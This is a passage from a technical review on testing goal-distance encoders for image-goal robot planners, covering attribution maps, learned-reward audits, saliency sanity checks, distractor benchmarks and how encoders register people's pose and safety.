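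Integrated gradients, a method designed for this problem, averages the gradient over a series of images that blend from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The results add up to the difference in score between the two images. The usual baseline is a black image, but a tester could use the goal image, whose distance to itself is zero. The pixel contributions would then add up to the whole goal distance, and pixels that match the goal image would get zero. The drawback is that the blended images contain half-transparent mugs, which the encoder probably never saw in training.

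Occlusion needs no gradients. The tester blurs or covers one region at a time, reruns the encoder, and records how the distance changes. A 14 × 14 grid takes 196 runs. But covering a mug with a grey square adds an unusual object to the scene, which may move the embedding more than hiding the mug does. If the camera is fixed, the tester can instead fill the region with the matching part of the goal photograph. This works well for a mug but badly for dimmed lights, because it leaves a bright square in a dark room.

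### Attributing a score to pairs of regions

All these maps treat the goal as fixed, so they can't show which part of the goal image a region is compared with. Suppose the goal image shows a mug on a shelf, but in the current view the mug is still on the table. A single-vector encoder might give the two images similar embeddings because both contain a mug. A map of the current view would mark the mug as important but wouldn't show that it had been matched to a mug in a different place.

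Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed a method called BiLRP that assigns a score to every pair of regions. It explains the dot product z·g, a common measure of similarity, in three steps:

1. Take one number in the current image's embedding and trace it back to the pixels, layer by layer, dividing it among the units of each layer in proportion to what they contributed.
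2. Do the same for the matching number in the goal image's embedding.
3. Multiply each region's share in one image by each region's share in the other, and add up these products over all the numbers in the embedding.

Eberle and colleagues prove that the pair scores add up exactly to the similarity for ReLU networks without bias terms. The proof doesn't cover transformers such as DINOv2. The method also needs two backward passes for each number in the embedding, or 384 passes for LeWorldModel. Eberle and colleagues found that a simpler version, based on plain gradients, is noisy and gets noisier in deeper networks.

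Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to look for encoders whose similarity scores depend on the wrong features. An encoder trained on medical images matched X-rays of COVID-19 patients partly by the text printed on them. CLIP, which was trained to match photographs with captions, relied on a logo in the corner when comparing two photographs of garbage trucks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which were trained on photographs alone, relied on the trucks. For photographs of people with fish, all three encoders relied on the people, not the fish.

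To test what the maps suggested, the researchers added the logo to every truck photograph, and the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they kept only the fish photographs that contained people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. The weaknesses shown in the maps were real, but the drops in accuracy were modest given how completely the logo and the people seemed to dominate.

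A goal distance needs one more step, because it is not a dot product:

‖z − g‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖g‖² − 2z·g.

Pairwise methods explain only the last term, the dot product. Suppose the goal embedding is (1, 0) and dimming the lamp moves the current embedding from (3, 0) to (3, 2). The dot product stays at 3, but the squared distance doubles from 4 to 8. A tester who looked only at the similarity would miss the lamp's effect. Applying the same method to the current image paired with itself explains the ‖z‖² term, since ‖z‖² is z·z.

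*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends pairwise maps to any pair of differentiable encoders whose score is a dot product, using a version of integrated gradients. A survey, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), notes that this method and BiLRP both take a product of two matrices but compute the matrices differently. In tests on CLIP, Moeller and colleagues picked an object named in a caption and checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the best other method. About half of the clear failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and offices, where the same objects usually appear together.

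Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, used masking instead of gradients. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of patches and words, records CLIP's similarity score each time, and fits a formula to the scores with one term for each patch or word and one for each pair. To compare methods, they joined four photographs into one image and wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects. Each method's score is the share of its explanation that links words to the right photographs, and random guessing scores 0.25.

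| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (gradients, no pairs) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (masking, no pairs) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues (pairs) | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions (pairs) | 0.83 | 0.86 |

This result follows partly from the test's design, since a single heat map cannot link each word to its own region. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) converts such maps into pairwise ones and reports better scores on a similar test for CLIP and two newer encoders.

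The ranking changed when Baniecki and colleagues removed patches and words in the order that each method suggested and measured the similarity. Moeller and colleagues' method did poorly on this test. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because it omits the effects of single regions and of pairs within the same input. This omission matters for a goal distance because ‖z‖² consists entirely of effects within the current image. FIxLIP includes these effects, but it takes a lot of computation. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million similarity scores for each explanation. The explanations also became less accurate as the number of patches grew, and two 14 × 14 grids contain 76,636 pairs of patches.

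Ordinary integrated gradients seems usable for a planner, because the goal image stays the same while the planner compares candidates. An owner can use a one-image map to find which part of the current view raises the distance, and needs a pairwise map only to find what the encoder has matched that part with. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that the method does not apply to language-vision encoders at all because the similarity depends on both inputs together.

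These accuracy figures all come from matching photographs with captions. Moeller and colleagues also show maps for pairs of photographs, which are closer to the image comparison in a goal distance, but the accuracy measured with captions may not hold for them. To save computation, they trace similarity back to a late layer of the network. Attention has already mixed information between patches by that layer, so their maps can attribute an effect to the wrong region, as the DINO-WM map can.

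### What the methods revealed about learned rewards

A goal distance is similar to a reward function, which gives an agent a score for each step that it learns to maximise. Engineers sometimes train a network to provide this score, and they then need to find out what changes it, just as they would with a goal distance. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied gradients, occlusion and hand-made inputs to such networks in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*.

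Michaud and colleagues' first environment was a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. The network took as input a picture from before each move and one from after it. To compute the true reward, it would have to find the block in the first picture and check whether the agent covered it in the second. The gradients were large only for the second picture, so the network had to be computing something else. They guessed that it gave 0 if a goal block appeared anywhere in the second picture, and 1 if it didn't.

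The gradients were consistent with this guess but could not confirm it, so the researchers drew pictures that never occur in the game. The network output nearly 1 when the goal block was removed, although the agent had reached nothing. It output nearly 0 when there were two blocks and the agent had just reached one of them, and a negative number when there were many blocks. Only these hand-made pictures showed that the network rewarded the absence of a visible block. On ordinary pictures, its output closely matched the true reward because the block disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it.

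Occlusion was more useful for two Atari games, where the important objects cover many pixels. In Breakout, blurring the ball changed the predicted reward most. In Seaquest, the most important region was the score display, which changes when the player earns points. The Breakout display updates one step too late to help. When the researchers hid the display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier, as expected from the maps.

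Yet the noisier predictions did less damage than one would expect. The researchers trained new agents on either the true or the learned reward, with the display shown or hidden, and measured how many points they earned.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 | 35% |
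| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Hiding the display also hurt agents trained on the true reward, so the shares in the last column are the fairer comparison. By that measure, the Seaquest network did no worse without the display it had relied on. Similarly, the grid network's outputs were badly wrong in a version of the grid with a goal block in both corners, but agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network still gave a higher score for reaching a block than for not reaching one.

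Michaud and colleagues conclude that because these methods treat every change in output as important, they flag many changes that don't affect behaviour. For example, swapping the scores of the two best outcomes changes the best behaviour, but multiplying every reward by ten does not. They had to train new agents to find out whether a change affected behaviour. Auditing a goal-image planner is easier, because scoring the same candidates again shows whether their order has changed.

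Hand-made pictures can also show situations that no sequence of actions would produce. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) compares sequences of actions instead. Its software takes part of an agent's recorded path and searches for a different path from the same starting point that would make an informative contrast. A person then sees both paths with their average rewards. For a goal distance, the two paths could be two ways of clearing the same mug.

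The test used one learned reward function, in a simulated burning building where an agent rescues people. In place of a human reader, a neural network was trained on 800 pairs of paths, described by 46 hand-chosen features, and then predicted the rewards of new paths. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards. Pairs from the most thorough search improved its predictions more than random pairs did, but each took about 15 seconds to find. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether a person would learn as much.

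The pairs were most informative when the search gave a lot of weight to large differences in reward. But if a goal distance leaves out something important, two paths that differ in that respect will have nearly the same score, and an audit that searches only for large differences will miss them. A tester should also search for pairs that have similar scores but that a person would judge very differently.

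### Maps that look right for the wrong reason

Some methods would draw a heat map that outlines the mug whatever the network had learned, so a convincing map can mislead. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrew the map at each stage. If the map reflects what the network learned, it should change as the weights are replaced.

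Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, produced almost the same map when every weight was random. Its map looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without training. Guided backpropagation also highlighted plausible parts of the image when the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn.

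With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, and the maps remained similar when the researchers ignored the sign of each pixel's contribution. When they included the signs, the correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A tester should compare the maps numerically and keep the signs, because in a goal distance the sign shows whether a region brings the view closer to the goal or further from it.

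The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that any explanation method should pass the check, however simple, but that passing doesn't prove a map is correct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a newer network, a transformer classifier that produces its own patch-level maps, and found that the maps changed a great deal when the weights were random.

The check needs care when a tester applies it to the patch map of a goal distance. If two photographs differ only by a mug, even an untrained encoder will probably produce its largest differences near the mug, because the pixels differ there. The trained encoder's map may look much the same, even though its arithmetic is exact. If so, the tester can learn little about what the encoder learned from where the bright patches are. The size of each patch's contribution is more informative, because it shows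 whether the mug accounts for a larger share of the distance than the dimmed lamp does, and whether training raised or lowered that share.

### From a map to a controlled test

Even when a saliency map is accurate, a person must still explain why a region matters, and that explanation can be wrong. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 90 papers on agents that learn by trial and error. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps, only 3 of which came with more direct experimental evidence.

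Atrey and colleagues tested the popular idea that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. One agent's map highlighted the tunnel, but when they mirrored the brick pattern, which moved the tunnel to the other side, the highlight did not move with it. It also didn't move with the tunnel when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The agent was apparently responding to something about the part of the screen where the tunnel had been, and not to tunnels in general.

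They recommend turning each map into a claim that an experiment could disprove. The claim should name the highlighted object, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should result. They also change the game's state and let the game redraw the picture, because blurring or masking pixels produces images the game could never show.

The owner of the table-clearing robot can follow the same pattern. If the back wall is bright on the patch map, the owner might hypothesize that the wall raises the distance when the lamp dims, and that this makes the planner choose a worse plan. The owner can test the first part by photographing the same table with the lamp bright and dim, and the second by scoring the same candidate plans from both photographs. With only a list of changes to try, the owner might never have considered the wall. An occlusion map might also have drawn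 attention to the checkerboard floor in Reacher, which researchers discovered by accident.

Dark regions can be just as useful. A patch is dark on the map when its vector matches the goal's, either because the two pictures look the same there or because the difference barely affects the encoder's output. If an object is in the current view but not the goal photograph, and the patches under it are dark, the object may not be affecting the distance. The owner can test this by removing the object and checking whether the distance changes.

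## Distractor benchmarks and planning success under changed appearance

Testing the distance can show that the back wall affects it more than it should, but not whether the robot will still clear the table. Distractor benchmarks measure that directly by running the whole planner in scenes with a changed appearance and counting its successes.

### The design and its history

The tester runs the planner in a simulator on a set of start and goal pairs and records how often it succeeds. The tester then changes only the scene's appearance, for instance by recolouring the floor or adding dots that drift without touching anything, and runs the planner again. The task and the physics stay the same, so a planner that ignored the change would succeed as often as before.

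Distractor benchmarks come from research on agents that learn by trial and error. The Distracting Control Suite (Stone and colleagues, 2021) added varying backgrounds, colours and camera positions to a standard set of simulated control tasks. Maes and colleagues list it among several benchmarks that each cover one family of tasks and only visual changes, unlike their own platform.

Sobal and colleagues applied the idea to predictive encoders in 2022, in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. Their scenes showed a moving dot on a noisy background, and probes tested whether the embedding recorded the dot's position. The encoders did well when the noise changed at every step and failed when it stayed fixed. As Toso and colleagues explain, a fixed background is easy to predict, so an encoder can do well in training by encoding the background and leaving out the dot.

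### The missing baseline for DINO-WM

In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used an early version of their platform to test DINO-WM on Push-T. DINO-WM succeeded 94% of the time with starts and goals from expert demonstrations. The table of changed appearances lists success rates of 10% for a new background colour, 18% for a new agent colour and 4% for a new agent size, alongside the 94% for no change. Recolouring the background appears to lower the success rate by 84 percentage points.

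That reading is almost certainly wrong. In the same paper, success also fell to 12% with nothing changed, when the starts and goals came from recordings of an agent acting at random. Maes and colleagues don't say there which recordings they used for the changed-appearance runs. In their fuller paper three months later, they repeat all 13 of DINO-WM's changed-appearance figures exactly, and this time they say that the starts and goals came from random-agent recordings. They also give a new baseline of 20% for those recordings.

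The table below shows some of the later figures and adds two more models. Like LeWorldModel, PLDM trains its own encoder and represents each image as a single vector.

| Push-T condition | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings, nothing changed | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Random-agent recordings, nothing changed | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| New background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
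| New agent colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| New block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| New agent size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| New agent shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| New position of the green marker | 32% | 18% | 4% |

Switching to random-agent recordings lowered DINO-WM's planning success by 72 percentage points, and recolouring the background lowered it by at most another 10. The second drop is uncertain because the changed-appearance figures are all multiples of 2%, which suggests only 50 episodes per condition and a fall from 10 successes to 5. Compared with the earlier baseline of 12%, nine of the 13 changes made no difference or seemed to help.

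The evidence against the other two models is much stronger. LeWorldModel's planning success fell from 50.8% to 6% when the background colour changed, a drop too large to be explained by chance. Maes and colleagues also tested background colours from around the colour wheel. LeWorldModel did well on those close to the original white and on greens, which match a green T-shaped marker in the drawing, but failed on strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relies on particular colour contrasts between the objects and the background.

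Some rows test more than appearance. A larger agent pushes the block differently, so the 4% for DINO-WM may partly reflect physics that the predictor never learned. Moving the green marker is a fairer test of appearance in versions where the marker doesn't show the target, like the one Toso and colleagues use. The platform also has a test that places solid squares at random positions in the image. Planning still worked with a few squares, but success fell quickly as more were added. The squares can also hide the block, so the drop may not come from changed appearance alone.

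The planner in these runs also had little chance to recover from a mistake. Each plan covered 25 steps, and the agent carried out the whole plan before taking a new picture. With a limit of 50 steps per episode, it planned only twice. A robot that replans after every action might have a smaller drop in success.

### How much fifty episodes can show

Toso and colleagues tested DINO-WM in PointMaze under four new backgrounds and with coloured dots that moved through the maze without affecting the ball. They report that its success fell by 10%, 25%, 30% and 40% under the four backgrounds and by 2.5% with the moving dots, relative to its success with the original background.

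They also tested two remedies. In domain randomisation, they trained DINO-WM on recordings of which 40% had altered background colours or gradients. The other remedy is a bisimulation encoder, the small network that filters DINOv2's features. Each condition had 50 episodes, so the percentages convert into these numbers of successes:

| PointMaze condition | DINO-WM | DINO-WM with domain randomisation | Bisimulation encoder |
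|---|---|---|---|
| Original background | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Slight change | 36 | 41 | 40 |
| Colour gradient | 30 | 41 | 38 |
| Large colour change | 28 | 34 | 43 |
| Large colour gradient | 24 | 32 | 39 |
| Moving dots | 39 | 41 | 41 |

The 2.5% loss is a single episode. If a planner's true success rate is 80%, the difference between two independent sets of 50 episodes has a standard deviation of 4 episodes, so DINO-WM's loss of 4 under the slight change could easily be chance. The bisimulation encoder gained 4 under the large colour change, and there is no obvious reason why a strange background should help it. DINO-WM's losses of 10, 12 and 16 are harder to attribute to chance. A tester would need about 440 independent episodes in each condition to reliably detect a real fall from 80% to 72%.

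Running the same starts and goals under both appearances makes better use of the episodes, because the tester can count how many outcomes flip in each direction. Suppose the number of successes falls from 40 to 30. If ten episodes changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, chance alone would produce a split this one-sided about once in 500 tries. If fifteen changed to failure and five to success, the totals would be the same but the evidence would be much weaker.

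Domain randomisation removed the losses under the two milder backgrounds but not under the two stronger ones. Toso and colleagues note that the large gradient lay outside the range of backgrounds used in training. The method is usually limited in this way because someone has to guess beforehand what will change. Under the two stronger backgrounds, the bisimulation encoder succeeded in 82 of 100 episodes, compared with 66 for domain randomisation.

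The bisimulation encoder's training rests on the idea that two scenes are alike if they lead to similar futures. Let w and w′ be the filtered embeddings of two recorded scenes, and let ŵ₊ and ŵ′₊ be the forecasts of what follows each. Training minimises

(‖w − w′‖ − γ‖ŵ₊ − ŵ′₊‖)²,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Two scenes that differ only in wallpaper should have the same future apart from the wallpaper, so the filter has no need to keep them apart. The standard definition of bisimulation also compares the rewards in the two scenes, but the researchers left rewards out because a goal-image planner has none.

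On Push-T, both models trained on only 1,000 samples. DINO-WM's successes fell from 24 out of 50 to 7 under the large colour change and to 6 with moving distractors, a relative loss of 75%. The bisimulation encoder's successes fell from 18 to 16 and 15 under the same changes. It was more robust but solved fewer episodes than DINO-WM in the original scene, which relative losses alone would not show. In PointMaze, a version of the filter built on SimDINOv2 lost only 3% on average, but it solved just 20 of 50 episodes in the original scene.

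With moving distractors, DINO-WM had one fewer success in PointMaze and 18 fewer in Push-T. The two tests differ in both task and amount of training data, so the results can't show which difference made the distractors more harmful in Push-T. The owner can't infer from the PointMaze result that a person walking past the table wouldn't harm planning.

### Distractors in the training recordings

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) adds coloured rectangles as distractors to both the training and test images. The rectangles slide along the edges of the picture at constant speed and never cover the task. The model, also called CF-JEPA, divides the 192 numbers that LeWorldModel uses to encode an image into 128 for what the agent controls and 64 for everything else. One small network is trained to predict the agent's action from the change in the 128 numbers. Another is trained to predict it from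 the change in the 64, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. The planner scores plans using only the 128 numbers.

They compared it with LeWorldModel and with SMWM, a variant that also has to recover the action but keeps one undivided embedding. Most entries in the table show average success over three training runs.

| Task and number of rectangles | LeWorldModel | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
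|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 2 | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Push-T, 2 | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Push-T, 16 | not reported | 36% | 76% |
| Push-T, 32 | not reported | 57% | 68% |
| Push-T, 64 | not reported | 27% | 57% |
| Two-Room, 2 | 33% | 98% | 95% |
| Two-Room, 32 | not reported | 46% | 82% |
| Cube, 2 | 42% | 84% | 85% |
| Cube, 128 | not reported | 73% | 70% |

CF-JEPA's planning success declines gradually, while SMWM's is erratic. SMWM did better on Push-T with 32 rectangles than with 16, and Byrd and colleagues think its embedding collapsed in only some training runs.

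These results show how well a model trains with distractors, not how it copes with something new. By one measure, LeWorldModel's embedding used about 48 directions on Reacher after ordinary training, but only about 2 after training with two rectangles. Its 7% therefore reflects failed training, and the owner can learn little from it about how an ordinarily trained LeWorldModel would handle an unfamiliar mug. CF-JEPA's 87% on Push-T shows that it can learn in a cluttered scene, because the rectangles in the test were like those in training. This is useful to an owner whose recordings will always contain some passing clutter.

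Without distractors, CF-JEPA succeeded less often than LeWorldModel on Reacher (61% against 86%) and Push-T (78% against 96%). Surprisingly, the Push-T version trained with distractor rectangles reached 87% even when the researchers removed them. They suspect that a plain Push-T scene has no irrelevant information to store in the 64 numbers, so the model stores some useful information there, which the planner never uses.

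On the Cube task, Byrd and colleagues found that success stayed the same when they covered the whole scene or turned the camera until the robot was out of frame. An action in this task directly specifies where the gripper should move, so the planner can succeed from the goal image alone. The score of 70% with 128 rectangles therefore does not measure whether the encoder still captures the current scene.

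To test perception properly, they built a reaching task in which the planner controls the arm's joints and has to see how the arm is bent. With 16 rectangles and a tolerance of 6 cm, CF-JEPA and SMWM did about equally well, with success rates of 83% and 79%. At 3 cm, the rates were 53% and 38%, although CF-JEPA's varied a good deal between training runs. A tester who used only the 6 cm tolerance would have missed most of the difference.

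### What a benchmark rewards

A robot does not control a hand reaching across the table, so if CF-JEPA's division works as intended, the hand should be encoded in the 64 numbers that the planner's cost function excludes. Byrd and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the uncontrolled part of the scene never affects the controlled part, and that handling a person working beside the robot would require extending it.

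The bisimulation encoder could similarly fail to register a person's hand. If people appear in the recordings but never affect how the arm or the mugs move, then the arm and mugs have the same future whether or not a hand is in the scene. The training term therefore does not push the filter to distinguish the two scenes.

In these benchmarks, a model that ignores every addition gets full marks, because none of the additions should change the plan. A tester could correct this by also adding objects that do matter, such as an obstacle in the agent's path, and scoring the two kinds of additions separately. A model that ignored every addition would then do well with the drifting dots and badly with the obstacle.

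### Other causes of failure

A fall in success may come from the predictor rather than the goal distance. In PointMaze, DINO-WM's success under the colour gradient rose from 30 to 41 out of 50 with domain randomisation. The encoder stays frozen, so domain randomisation can't change the embedding of any real image or the distance between two such embeddings. The gain must have come from better predictions, so the predictor caused at least part of the original drop in success.

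Huo, Song and Luo (2026), in *Flow-JEPA*, also suggest that the predictor affects how much a distractor reduces planning success. They added a patch of random noise to the background, away from the agent and the objects, and LeWorldModel's average success over four tasks fell from 86% to 67%. They then replaced its predictor, which forecasts one step at a time, with one that generates all the future embeddings together. The new model reached 92% without noise and 86% with it.

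This comparison is less clean than the one with DINO-WM because the encoder trains with the predictor, so it may have changed too. The researchers also used a smaller patch of noise on Push-T, where the size they used elsewhere made LeWorldModel almost useless. The smaller patch makes the comparison more informative, but it also means the average loss depends partly on how much noise they chose.

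Forecast error alone doesn't show which episodes fail. Maes and colleagues measured it for LeWorldModel and PLDM in 256 Push-T episodes at each of four levels of unfamiliarity. The errors grew as the scenes became less familiar, but at each level the successful and failed episodes had similar ranges of error. The predictor could still be causing the failures, because the direction of an error matters as well as its size.

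Planner settings also affect success. When Toso and colleagues let the bisimulation model plan ten steps ahead instead of five, its success rate rose from 76–80% to 88% under the original background, the slight change and the colour gradient. That gain was larger than any difference between the three backgrounds. A tester comparing two encoders should therefore give both the same search budget and horizon, and check that neither result depends on one particular choice of these settings.

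Success rates also vary when nothing important has changed. BuGhanem and colleagues compared the original simulators with their own near-identical versions, and LeWorldModel's success rate on Cube, averaged over three evaluation runs, was 74.0% with the original and 71.3% with theirs. A gap of two or three points between separately trained models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

A planner may also keep succeeding after its distance has shifted a lot, so success doesn't show that the distance is unaffected. The shift may add the same amount to every candidate, frequent replanning may correct the errors, or, as on Cube, the planner may barely need the current view. Such a system could still fail on a harder task with less room for error.

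### Runs that isolate the distance

A simulator lets the tester remove the predictor. For each candidate plan, the tester restores the saved starting state, carries out the actions, renders the true outcome and encodes that image. The planner then compares these encoded outcomes with the goal image. Singh's experiment on Two-Room instead kept the predictor and replaced the cost function.

| Run | What the planner scores | Cost | Possible causes of poor results |
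|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Forecast embeddings | Embedding distance | Encoder, predictor or search |
| True outcomes | Embeddings of rendered true outcomes | Embedding distance | Encoder or search |
| True outcomes and true cost | The simulator's own record of the outcome | Distance between true states | Search, or goals that require a detour |

The tester does the first two runs under both the original and the changed appearance, with the same starts, goals and random seeds. The third run uses no pictures, so a change of appearance can't affect it and the tester needs to do it only once. It shows how well the search does with a perfect predictor and an accurate record of the scene.

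Suppose a new background cuts planning success from 80% to 50% (the figures here are invented). If success falls only from 90% to 88% when the planner scores true outcomes instead of predicted ones, the distance still ranks outcomes well and the predictor causes most of the loss. Domain randomisation might then help. If success with true outcomes falls from 90% to 55%, the distance itself has become misleading. Domain randomisation could do little about that with a frozen encoder, so the engineer would need a filter or a different encoder.

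A search that scores 9,000 candidates of 25 steps each takes 225,000 simulated steps to produce one plan. The planner scores only the final embedding, though, so the tester needs to render only 9,000 images. BuGhanem and colleagues' library suits this search because it can advance many copies of a scene at once without rendering them. They report no success rates under changed appearance.

The test takes less compute if the tester also skips the search. The tester fixes a few hundred candidate plans, renders their true outcomes under both appearances, and checks whether the same outcome has the smallest distance to the goal image each time. If not, the tester uses the simulator's record to measure how much worse the new choice is. As in the displacement test, the tester should change the current view alone, the goal image alone, and both together.

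The owner of the table-clearing robot can run a similar test without a simulator by arranging the table by hand in ten states, from untouched to clear, including a few bad outcomes such as a mug on its side. With the camera on a tripod, the owner photographs each state under the bright lamp and again under the dim one, then ranks each set of photographs by distance to the goal image. The test uses no predictor or search, so if the tipped mug ranks closer to the goal than the clear table only under the dim lamp, the distance measure is causing the error.

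## Testing whether a person's pose and safety move the distance

The owner of the table-clearing robot most needs to know how the goal distance changes when someone is sitting at the table. A limited literature search in October 2026 found no published experiment that moves or endangers a person in the scene and reports how far the embedding or the goal distance shifts. Majumdar and colleagues put a person beside their robot's table, but they measured how often a policy grasped an object. The nearest evidence comes from probes of human pose, from fall detection, and from robots that must avoid spills, heat or an obstacle.

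### Presence, pose and safety

A test should separate the effects of a person's presence, pose and safety on an embedding. Presence means that all or part of a person is in the picture. Pose is visible geometry, such as where the hand is or whether the person is upright. Safety depends on the body, the objects around it and what happens next, so it can differ between scenes that share a pose or look alike. For example, someone lying on a sofa may have the same pose as someone lying on the floor after a fall, and a cup of scalding coffee looks like a cup of cold coffee.

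An encoder can capture a person's presence and pose perfectly and still give a distance that doesn't indicate whether the person is safe. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 3 if a hand is in view and 0 if not, and the second is the hand's position across the table. The robot arm's path crosses the table at position 0, and the goal image shows an empty table.

| Scene | Embedding | Squared distance to the goal |
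|---|---|---|
| No hand | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Hand to the left of the path | (3, −1) | 10 |
| Hand in the path | (3, 0) | 9 |
| Hand to the right of the path | (3, 1) | 10 |

Moving the hand from left to centre puts it in danger, and moving it from centre to right takes it out of danger, but both movements displace the embedding by 1. The distance to the goal image is also lower when the hand is in the path than when it is on either side. That order comes from the invented coordinates, but nothing in an encoder's training makes the distance increase with danger.

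Most of the distance in the table comes from a person's presence, because the goal image shows no one. Including a seated person in the goal image wouldn't solve this, because the distance would then rise when that person stood up or left.

### What encoders record about people

Probes can read human pose from current video encoders. In *Human-JEPA*, Wei, Sun and Zhao (2026) froze several encoders and trained the same kind of probe on each to locate people's joints in photographs. V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the encoder in V-JEPA 2-AC, reached an average precision of 0.614, where 1 is perfect. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, reached 0.564. Sapiens2, a larger encoder trained specifically on images of people, reached 0.591, so general video training preserves pose about as well as specialised training does.

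V-JEPA 2's frozen features also keep some fine cues about contact, according to *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026). The paper tested whether the model can recognise actions that people only pretend to perform, which depends on small physical details. A probe on the frozen encoder came close to the performance of VideoMAE, a video network whose weights the researchers had fully adjusted for the task.

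Falls are harder to detect, at least in an unfamiliar room. For *SAFER-Activities*, Lamsal, Wickramatilake and colleagues (2026) filmed volunteers acting out falls and everyday movements. They cropped the video to the person, ran the crops through frozen encoders, and trained linear classifiers on the laboratory recordings. Then they tested the classifiers on new people in the laboratory and in a home that was not in the training data. The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only if the classifier finds most real cases and raises few false alarms.

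| Encoder | Falling, laboratory | Falling, new home | Lying, laboratory | Lying, new home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 81.7% |
| CLIP | 84.9% | 9.9% | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| VideoMAE | 89.5% | 49.0% | 91.6% | 84.7% |

The classifiers could still recognise a lying person in the new home but missed many or all of the falls. The embeddings may still contain the information needed to detect falls, because the direction a probe learns in one room may be wrong for another. DINOv3's score for walking also dropped, from 92.9% to 24.5%, so the problem wasn't limited to dangerous events. The researchers averaged the DINOv3 and CLIP features over 16 frames, which removes the order of a movement. Classifiers that used only the positions of the person's joints still scored 71% to 80% on falls in the home.

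In these recordings, the "fall" label ends and "lie down" begins when the person reaches the ground, so "lie down" covers both someone resting and someone who can't get up. Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) use separate labels for "fallen" and "lying" in *OmniFall* because medical professionals told them the difference is essential for finding people who remain on the ground after a fall. Two vision-language models with no special training confused the two states. Networks trained on synthetic videos that show people staying down after a fall did substantially better.

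Sometimes an image barely shows whether a person is safe. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026), a language model with video input screened thermal recordings of 32 × 24 pixels for falls. It missed all 24 falls from a bed, because at that resolution a person on the bed and a person on the floor below it differ by only a few rows of pixels.

These results show what information a classifier can extract, but not how much that information affects the distance. Schneider and colleagues provide some evidence about distance. They plotted frozen embeddings from three networks in two dimensions, and staged, real and synthetic videos formed largely separate groups. Such plots distort distances, but they suggest that a video's setting may move its embedding more than whether the person in it has fallen.

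In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared how much a robot's gripper and the object it is meant to move affect the distance to a goal. They used the planner that Terver and colleagues released, on nine simulated tasks. Moving only the gripper by 5 cm raised the distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object just far enough off target to fail the task. A linear probe on the same features could locate the object accurately. Even when the planner used the simulator's exact physics instead of forecasts, it solved none of 72 episodes. It solved 65 with the same distance measure when the target was nearer, a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration.

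Sakib and colleagues attribute the imbalance to size, because an arm fills more of the picture than an object does. They found a similar bias with raw pixels and four other encoders, including DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2. If size also matters for people, a seated person could account for most of the distance, while the few centimetres between a safe hand and a trapped one would add very little.

### Dangers that the camera does not show

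*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes two ways a world model can lack information about safety. In an estimation gap, the robot can't tell from its observations whether the scene is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, it can tell from its observations that a failure has happened but can't foresee it. The researchers created one gap of each kind in cooking tasks on a real robot arm. The tasks involved no people or goal images. Safety filters, which check each proposed action and can override it, used the world models' embeddings.

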